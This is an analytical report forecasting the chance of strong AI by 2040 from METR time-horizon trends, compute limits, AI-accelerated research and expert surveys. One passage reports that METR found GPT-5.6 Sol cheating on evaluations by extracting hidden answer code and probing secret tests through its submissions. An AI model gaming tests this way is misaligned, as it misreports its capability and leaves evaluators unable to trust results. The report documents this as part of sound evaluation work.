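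The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Their chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

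### The series and its doubling times

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of those estimates and two later ones, for Claude Opus 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) and Claude Mythos Preview (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
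|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | at least 16 hours | too long for the suite to measure |

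(METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so its current values for the older models differ a little from these.)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. With the larger suite, METR still got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate therefore depends on the starting date, and later starting dates leave fewer models to measure. It also depends on the tasks. When METR changed the suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, so the change of tasks by itself made progress look faster.

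The faster rates may also not apply to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of AI capability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model makes many attempts and software rewards the successful ones. A planner who cares mostly about programmers could reasonably use the four-month rate, but the seven-month rate seems safer for nurses' paperwork or legal advice, although it is also a rate for software.

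### How many doublings are left

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. To get from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes

$\log_2(2000/16) \approx 7$

doublings. GPT-4's successors have already achieved eight since March 2023, so the remaining distance is shorter than the one covered in the last three years. At four months each, the seven doublings take about 2.3 years from May 2026 and end in autumn 2028. At seven months each they take about four years and end in mid-2030. There are 176 months between May 2026 and the end of 2040, so the horizon will reach a working year by then unless the average doubling time exceeds 25 months. That is more than three times the slowest rate in METR's series.

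Succeeding half the time is a low standard, so the 80% horizon is worth projecting too. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts that horizon at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. From there, a working year is nine doublings away, which would take three years at the faster rate and a little over five at the slower one. The break-even doubling time drops to just under 20 months, or to about 19 months if the true starting point is nearer three hours than four.

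The assumption drafted earlier in terms of three-month projects is easier to meet, because 500 hours is two doublings short of 2,000.

### Few long tasks, and some cheating

All of these calculations start from a number that METR distrusts. On the day it added Mythos Preview to the chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had timed people on just five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, METR can't tell where it would begin to fail. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers almost four doublings. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how noisy the estimate is.

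Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts, and METR endorsed neither figure.

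The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate and less than three years at the slower one. An error that large would seriously undermine a forecast for 2028. But a forecaster looking fourteen years ahead to 2040 can be wrong about the starting point by a factor of 20 and still get the same answer, provided she has the growth rate right.

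Other complaints about METR's method also mostly concern the starting point. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks are contrived. For example, few of them penalize mistakes, and none requires the agent to work with or against another agent. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong. If contrived tasks made every model look ten times as capable as it is, correcting for this would move the line down by a constant amount without changing its slope, and year-long tasks would arrive 13 to 23 months later. The complaint would invalidate the projection only if progress were also slower on real work than on the benchmark.

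METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including driving and using ordinary computer programs, though with weaker data. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon a hundred times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling.

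### From clean tasks to messy work

Employers expect more than 80% reliability for a lot of work. A firm would not keep a bookkeeper whose accounts were wrong one year in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take a great many very short tasks, but its formula allows a rough guess. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, *b* is 1, and the odds of success on a task are the 50% horizon, *h*, divided by the task's length, *t*. The model would then have 99-to-1 odds of success on tasks of 16/99 of an hour, or about ten minutes. Reaching that reliability on year-long tasks would take 13.6 doublings from Mythos Preview's level. At four months per doubling, that would happen in late 2030, and at seven months, in 2034. The break-even doubling time would be 13 months.

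METR's people and agents also start each task without knowing the project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who knows the project might need far less time. This makes horizons look longer than they would in an office. It also leaves learning on the job unmeasured, so a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could still fail that part of the drafted assumption.

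A task's length is only one kind of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on freelance projects did not fall as the projects took people longer. In November 2026, METR published tests that included more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and several that call for judgement. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

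The best evidence on messy work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI has estimated how often its agents succeed, without help, at tasks its own researchers give them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

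Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the famous charts of fast AI progress are badly misleading. He finds that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some gap was expected because METR's tasks suit people without context, but it was expected to be at most tenfold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from METR's trend.

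Both could be right. With two success rates for each month, it is possible to draw METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's figures, taking tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and the longer group as 5.7:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

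A curve through two points is weak evidence, especially at the 80% level, which lies well outside the range of the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. But a plausible reason for the pattern is that agents fail at some kinds of tasks for reasons unrelated to length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If a whole class of tasks fails regardless of length, making the tasks shorter won't bring the average up to 80%. Agents could then get much better at long tasks of the kinds they are good at, and the 80% horizon would barely increase.

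At an 80% success rate, going from 16-minute tasks in October 2026 to tasks that take a working year requires about 13 doublings. At five months each, they would take until early 2032. At 19 months each, they would take until about 2046. The 19-month rate, which comes from real research tasks, is the only measured rate here slow enough to put the milestone after 2040. It is also the least certain, and it covers only seven months. The tasks may also have changed over those months, since OpenAI's September report in the same series says that researchers were handing over harder and longer jobs.

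### Money, chips, power and data

The current rate of AI progress is uncertain, but it depends on inputs that have grown quickly. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025), Negele, Juijn and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, training data 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) threefold. They see no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined limits from electricity, chip production, data and delays in moving information between chips. It similarly concluded that training compute could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits.

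Neither analysis extends to 2040, and the growth cannot continue that long. If the largest training run of 2026 costs $1 billion and, because chips are getting cheaper, the cost only triples each year, it will reach $81 billion by 2030, which the largest companies could pay. By 2035 it will be $20 trillion, about a sixth of what the world now produces in a year, and by 2040 about forty times the world's current annual output. Starting from $100 million instead would delay these figures by about two years. Unless AI has made the world economy enormously larger, growth in spending has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, probably in the early 2030s.

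Physical limits could slow these trends sooner. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and new power stations and transmission lines take a long time to get approved. Data is also a constraint, because reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers. Developers can produce millions of these in mathematics, but not in fields such as management. Governments might also restrict large training runs.

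Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower compute growth would slow growth in the time horizon proportionally. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute, so algorithmic progress would slow too. Under one projection of OpenAI's compute, their model puts a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend does.

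The same assumption can be applied to the milestones above. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fivefold a year, and that from 2031 compute grows only 40% a year, roughly what a constant budget would buy if chips improved at that rate. The doubling time would then lengthen to about 33 months.

| Year-long tasks at | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 7 months to 2030, then every 33 |
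|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, METR's tasks | 7.0 | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 80% success, METR's tasks | 9.0 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 99% success, METR's tasks | 13.6 | 2030 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 80% success, OpenAI's research tasks | 12.9 | 2031 | 2034 | 2046 |

The last column shows why some people expect strong AI either by the early 2030s or much later. Milestones that AI reaches before the money runs short arrive on time or nearly so, but those it narrowly fails to reach by then are delayed by more than a decade. A planner who accepts this should put a lot of her probability before about 2033 instead of spreading it evenly over the years to 2040. If strong AI hasn't arrived by about 2033, she should lower her estimate for the rest of the decade rather than assume it must be due.

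The projected dates depend heavily on the assumption of proportionality. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year whatever happened to compute, the doubling time after 2030 would be about 13 months instead of 33, and the two late milestones would arrive in about 2037. Modern AI has never gone through a long period of flat compute, so there is little evidence for choosing between these cases.

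METR's data can't show whether a slowdown is coming. An exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, but an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early stages. METR points out that tiny differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Algorithms might even improve faster if AI systems did more of the research. By late 2026 there was serious evidence that this had begun at one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's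 own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR, which had access to both the public and private versions of the report, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

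Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations. METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate, and METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with METR's 80%, and outsiders can't resolve the conflict without the redacted evidence.

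Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole might move only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the research work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, all the work together would take about half as long. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the research would go only 2.2 times as fast overall.

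OpenAI described a similar constraint in its September report. It expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and named compute as another. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

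METR has also tested whether agents are worth their cost as researchers. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes people about $2,500 worth of effort. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. The agents were competitive with people on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones. Contestants had already set 78 records, which left few easy gains, and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are weaker than the models behind Anthropic's acceleration.

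A faster pace does not have to compound. If AI makes research twice as fast and the effect stops there, every remaining doubling takes half as long, and that is all. Compounding means that each doubling of the horizon speeds up the next. Suppose that the first takes *d* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

$T = d \, \dfrac{1 - q^{n}}{1 - q}$

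months. Better AI pushes *q* down. Harder problems and scarce compute push it up. With *d* at four months, the seven doublings to a working year take 28 months at a constant pace, 21 if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 38 if each is 10% longer. The difference is small because seven is a small number. For the 13.6 doublings needed at 99% reliability, it can be huge. If each took 20% longer than the one before, they would take 18 years, and the last would come in 2044.

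Nobody has measured *q*. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion, and it thought AI's share of the speed-up was growing. That is some reason to expect *q* below 1 for a year or two, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s, when compute may be growing slowly. OpenAI's records also suggest that the work left to people will be mostly the kind that AI is slowest to learn. A forecaster should probably treat AI-assisted research as making an early arrival more likely, but not count on it to keep the trend going if compute stalls.

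For the kind of task METR measures, only a severe and early slowdown would keep AI from completing year-long projects by 2040. A forecast that doesn't assume at least this capability needs a specific reason. Strong AI must also be reliable on tasks that nobody has simplified for it, and the trend there is still uncertain. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. This is a sensible trigger, and AI may soon meet it on METR's measurements. The 80% horizon on real research tasks would be more informative. By the summer of 2028, it will pass four hours if it begins to double every five months, but will be about half an hour if it continues to double every 19 months.

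## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say about 2040

Extrapolation gives a forecaster a wide range of dates but no probability, so she could look instead at what other people expect. AI researchers, professional forecasters and hobbyists have published dates for something like strong AI, ranging from 2027 to 2116. Very few of them estimated how likely it is by the end of 2040. Most gave a median year, which she has to convert into a probability.

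A median of 2042 means a chance a little under 50% by 2040, and a median of 2032 means a chance well above it. To be more exact, she needs to know how widely the forecaster spread the rest of the probability. A convenient assumption is that a wait of more than twice the median is as likely as a wait of less than half of it. Then

$P(\text{by 2040}) = \Phi\left(\dfrac{\ln(t/m)}{s}\right)$

where *m* is the median wait in years from the date of the forecast, *t* is the wait until 2040, *s* measures the spread, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Other curves would give somewhat different figures, so the results below are rough.

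### AI researchers

In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, the forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24. If the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, its log has a standard deviation of ln(24/4)/1.28 = 1.4, which gives a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years after the survey. The same method gives 13% for full automation of labour.

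AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median forecasts were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. Assuming the same spreads as in 2023, these medians imply a 47% chance of HLMI and a 15% chance of full automation by 2040.

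In 2023, two ways of asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) produced median waits of 17 and 34 years, which convert to a 50% and a 31% chance of HLMI by 2040.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

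Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year, supposing that it happens. The median expert answered 80% for the first part and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039. Quoting 2050 alone drops the one chance in five that the panel never agrees at all this century. The chance by 2039 is

$0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$

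and one more year brings it to about 22%. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. If their spread was similar to the experts', they put about 26% on 2040. (Multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't necessarily give the answer of any actual panellist.)

Some other LEAP results need careful reading. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that one question, about slow, moderate and rapid progress, asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. An answer of 30% is therefore a predicted vote share, not the probability of the scenario. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of a vote. If strong AI arrived in 2039 and the panel didn't agree that it had until 2042, the vote would come too late to count.

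The experts also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that runs from minor inventions to the rise of humans. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would have as much impact as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would have more. The combined 35% is higher than the 22% chance they gave AGI. Part of the difference arises because the 35% is an average and the 22% is a median, but many of these experts also seem to think AI could change the world enormously without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

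### Platforms, canvasses and polls

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and later be scored on them, has two long-running questions about AGI. To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass several older tests, including a text-only Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The question about the "first general AI system" adds a harder Turing test and requires the system to assemble a complicated model car with a robot. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed median forecasts of August 2028 for the weak version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the general one, from about 1,900.

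The probability by 2040 also depends on the spread around those medians. For the general question, it is 82% with the LEAP experts' narrower spread (about 0.9) and 73% with the AI researchers' wider one. For the weak question, it is above 90% with either spread, but a planner should ignore that question because it describes a system far short of strong AI.

In autumn 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts and analysts how likely it was that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered, 45% called it likely, 49% called it unlikely, and 6% didn't know. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If everyone who said "likely" meant 75% and everyone who said "unlikely" meant 25%, the average probability among those with a view would be 49%. If they meant 90% and 10%, it would be 48%. The average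 changes little between these assumptions because the split was nearly even, but a different group of respondents could have produced a different result.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a more recent poll. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when a system would match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of these researchers, 22% said AGI in this sense already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. So about two thirds expected it by 2031 or thought it had already come. Nobody knows how confident they were, so this poll can't be converted into a probability as easily as the earlier one. The 22% who said AGI already exists were also using a low bar, since present systems do not meet an employer's standard.

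Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is only one blogger's view, but it forecasts something close to strong AI. It gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A straight line between the last two points gives about 64% by 2040.

### The AI Futures Project

The shortest timelines here come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace all of the company's human researchers. Only Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, would certainly count as strong AI, because it is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

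In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the group had added two ways of estimating the date, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. With Brendan Halstead's settings, their model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident, partly because unforeseen problems could arise, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

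In November, after METR reported on the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Under the formula above, using the researchers' wide spread, even a 35% chance before 2028 implies roughly 90% by 2040.

The forecasts in both updates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The August forecasts are explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. For someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown lasting past 2040, a forecast of 90% therefore falls to about 60%.

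### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Published result | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | Median 2047 | 40% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | 13% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | Median 2042 | 47% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | Median 2098 | 15% |
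| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | 22% |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | 26% |
| Elon University's canvass, autumn 2023 | Scientific consensus that AGI exists | 45% likely, 49% unlikely | about 49% |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI, with robotics | Median October 2032 | 73–82% |
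| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 | 64% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | about 90%, if nobody slows it down |

The two AI Impacts milestones are nearly equivalent, so they give the clearest measure of how much wording affects forecasts. In the same month, people drawn from the same pool gave one milestone a 47% chance and the other 15%.

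Better definitions would probably not remove most of the disagreement, and using a single definition would widen some of the gaps, because forecasters often gave higher probabilities to milestones with stricter definitions. HLMI includes physical work and must be cheaper than people, so it looks harder than LEAP's AGI in both respects, yet AI researchers gave it more than twice the probability that the LEAP experts gave AGI. TED-AI has to match the very best human experts, and its forecasters gave the highest figure in the table.

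Part of the remaining difference between the AI Impacts and LEAP results comes from how each combines responses. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning survey responses into one curve requires judgement both in fitting a distribution to each response and in aggregating the distributions. AI Impacts averages its respondents' curves, while LEAP reports the median expert's figures. If three people give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 90% for 2040, the median is 20% and the average is 40%. A minority with short timelines therefore moves the AI Impacts result much more than LEAP's.

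The rest is real disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and roughly half to differences between experts. Everyone on the panel had read the same definitions, so better wording would do little to reduce either. Sarma and colleagues also find that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

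### What interest rates imply

Bond traders don't fill in surveys about AGI, but they lose money if they are wrong about the economy. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher if markets expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have even less. In a simplified standard model, the real rate is

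$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$

where ρ is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year means a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% means a rate of 31%. Thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded about 1.5% when they wrote. They concluded that markets did not expect AI of this kind, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

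That comparison works for someone who is certain. For someone who isn't, the effect is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a bond pays out in 20 years, and the payment is worthless to its holder if transformative AI has arrived, because she is then either fabulously rich or dead. If the probability of that is *p*, the bond loses a fraction *p* of its value, and its yearly yield rises by

$-\ln(1-p)/20$

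A *p* of 80% adds 8 percentage points to the real interest rate, 50% adds 3.5, and the LEAP experts' 22% adds only 1.2. These are upper limits, because the payment would probably keep some of its value. Low real rates are good evidence that bond traders did not share the AI Futures Project's expectations. But they don't show whether traders' *p* was 22% or zero, because nobody knows to within one percentage point what the rate would be without AI.

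The argument also concerns explosive growth or extinction, and strong AI might cause neither by 2040. If slow adoption limited the extra growth to one percentage point a year, interest rates would rise by only about one point, and strong AI could arrive by 2040 without planners having seen any sign of it in the bond market.

One reply is that traders could be wrong. A fund that bet against long bonds in 2023 because of AI might have had to wait many years to be proved right, and few investors would have kept their money in it that long. Another reply is that workers who expect AI to take their wages have a reason to save more now, which would push interest rates down.

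In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, the fall means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It would be strange if better AI made transformative AI seem less likely, unless investors had expected even more from the releases. This is a reason to be wary of inferring AI timelines from bond prices.

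Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment in AI, such as spending on data centres, as a signal from informed people with money at stake. This signal is compatible with the previous one, even though they seem to conflict, because a data centre can be very profitable in an economy that grows at 3%.

### Who answers

The AI Impacts survey has the largest sample, but its respondents know how to build AI systems and have no particular record of forecasting them. The December 2024 round also predates every model discussed in the previous two sections except GPT-4, and its results were more than 18 months old when they were published. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The median date for HLMI moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds. If it had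 moved another five years earlier by the end of 2026, the chance of HLMI by 2040 would be about 57%, but nobody has measured whether such a shift occurred.

The LEAP panel is more recent and mixes specialists with proven forecasters, but its members get hardly any feedback on a question about 2050. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and people who find short timelines plausible are probably more likely to answer a question about AGI. They also have to forecast whether somebody will run particular tests. A system might be able to pass all of them for years before anyone sets up the one that involves a model car.

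The AI Futures Project is a small group publicly committed to short timelines, and it called for a pause in frontier AI development in its November update. It publishes its models and explains its errors, so its forecasts are easier to check than any others in the table. Company leaders have the most information, but they also stand to gain the most from optimism. The Elon and Cybernews respondents are too few and too self-selected for their answers to be conclusive.

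### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest people but late enough that the predictor may have retired by then. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and much like older predictions that had already failed.

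AI Impacts' median date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If AI were always 20 years away, the date would instead have become one year later every year. However, 18 years is still within the range that Armstrong and Sotala warned about. Forecasts before 2016 were not always as late as 2061. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an older survey, gives a median estimate of an even chance by around 2040–2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075.

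No forecast of strong AI has been proved right so far, but many forecasts of smaller steps can now be checked. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute (2025) later compared some of their forecasts with events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%.

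LEAP's more recent forecasts also look too low. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would rise from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, so AI would get there in early 2027 if the time horizon doubled every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute itself said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

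In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

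AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this. It tracks the loudest public predictions about AI, and by 4 September only one of the five it had settled was correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the predictions were chosen for their loudness, and one that comes true six months late still counts as a failure.

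Lateness of that kind matters little for a 2040 forecast. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, mention that leaders at the top AI companies expect AGI in one to four years. If the wait were three times as long, AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2038. But an error found over six months may not scale up to four years, because the last obstacles may be different in kind from those AI has overcome so far.

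The same doubt applies to the underestimates. Most of the resolved questions concern benchmarks, where AI improves fastest. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, an expert could greatly underestimate progress on METR's tasks and still be about right on AGI. But experts who have just missed a forecast for the current year by this much deserve less deference on 2040, and 22% is probably too low.

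### Dates that move both ways

Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models of training compute. They call these methods independent, but the people behind all three read the same papers and look at the same METR chart. A mistake in the chart would skew all three in the same direction.

Some forecasts have moved later. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on the Metaculus questions went from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, which would be around 2030. By July 2026, the median for the general question was October 2032. Part of this kind of drift is automatic, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates in a distribution and pushes the median back, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. Lifland's median for AGI also moved later during 2025, from 2031 to 2035, before moving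 earlier again in 2026.

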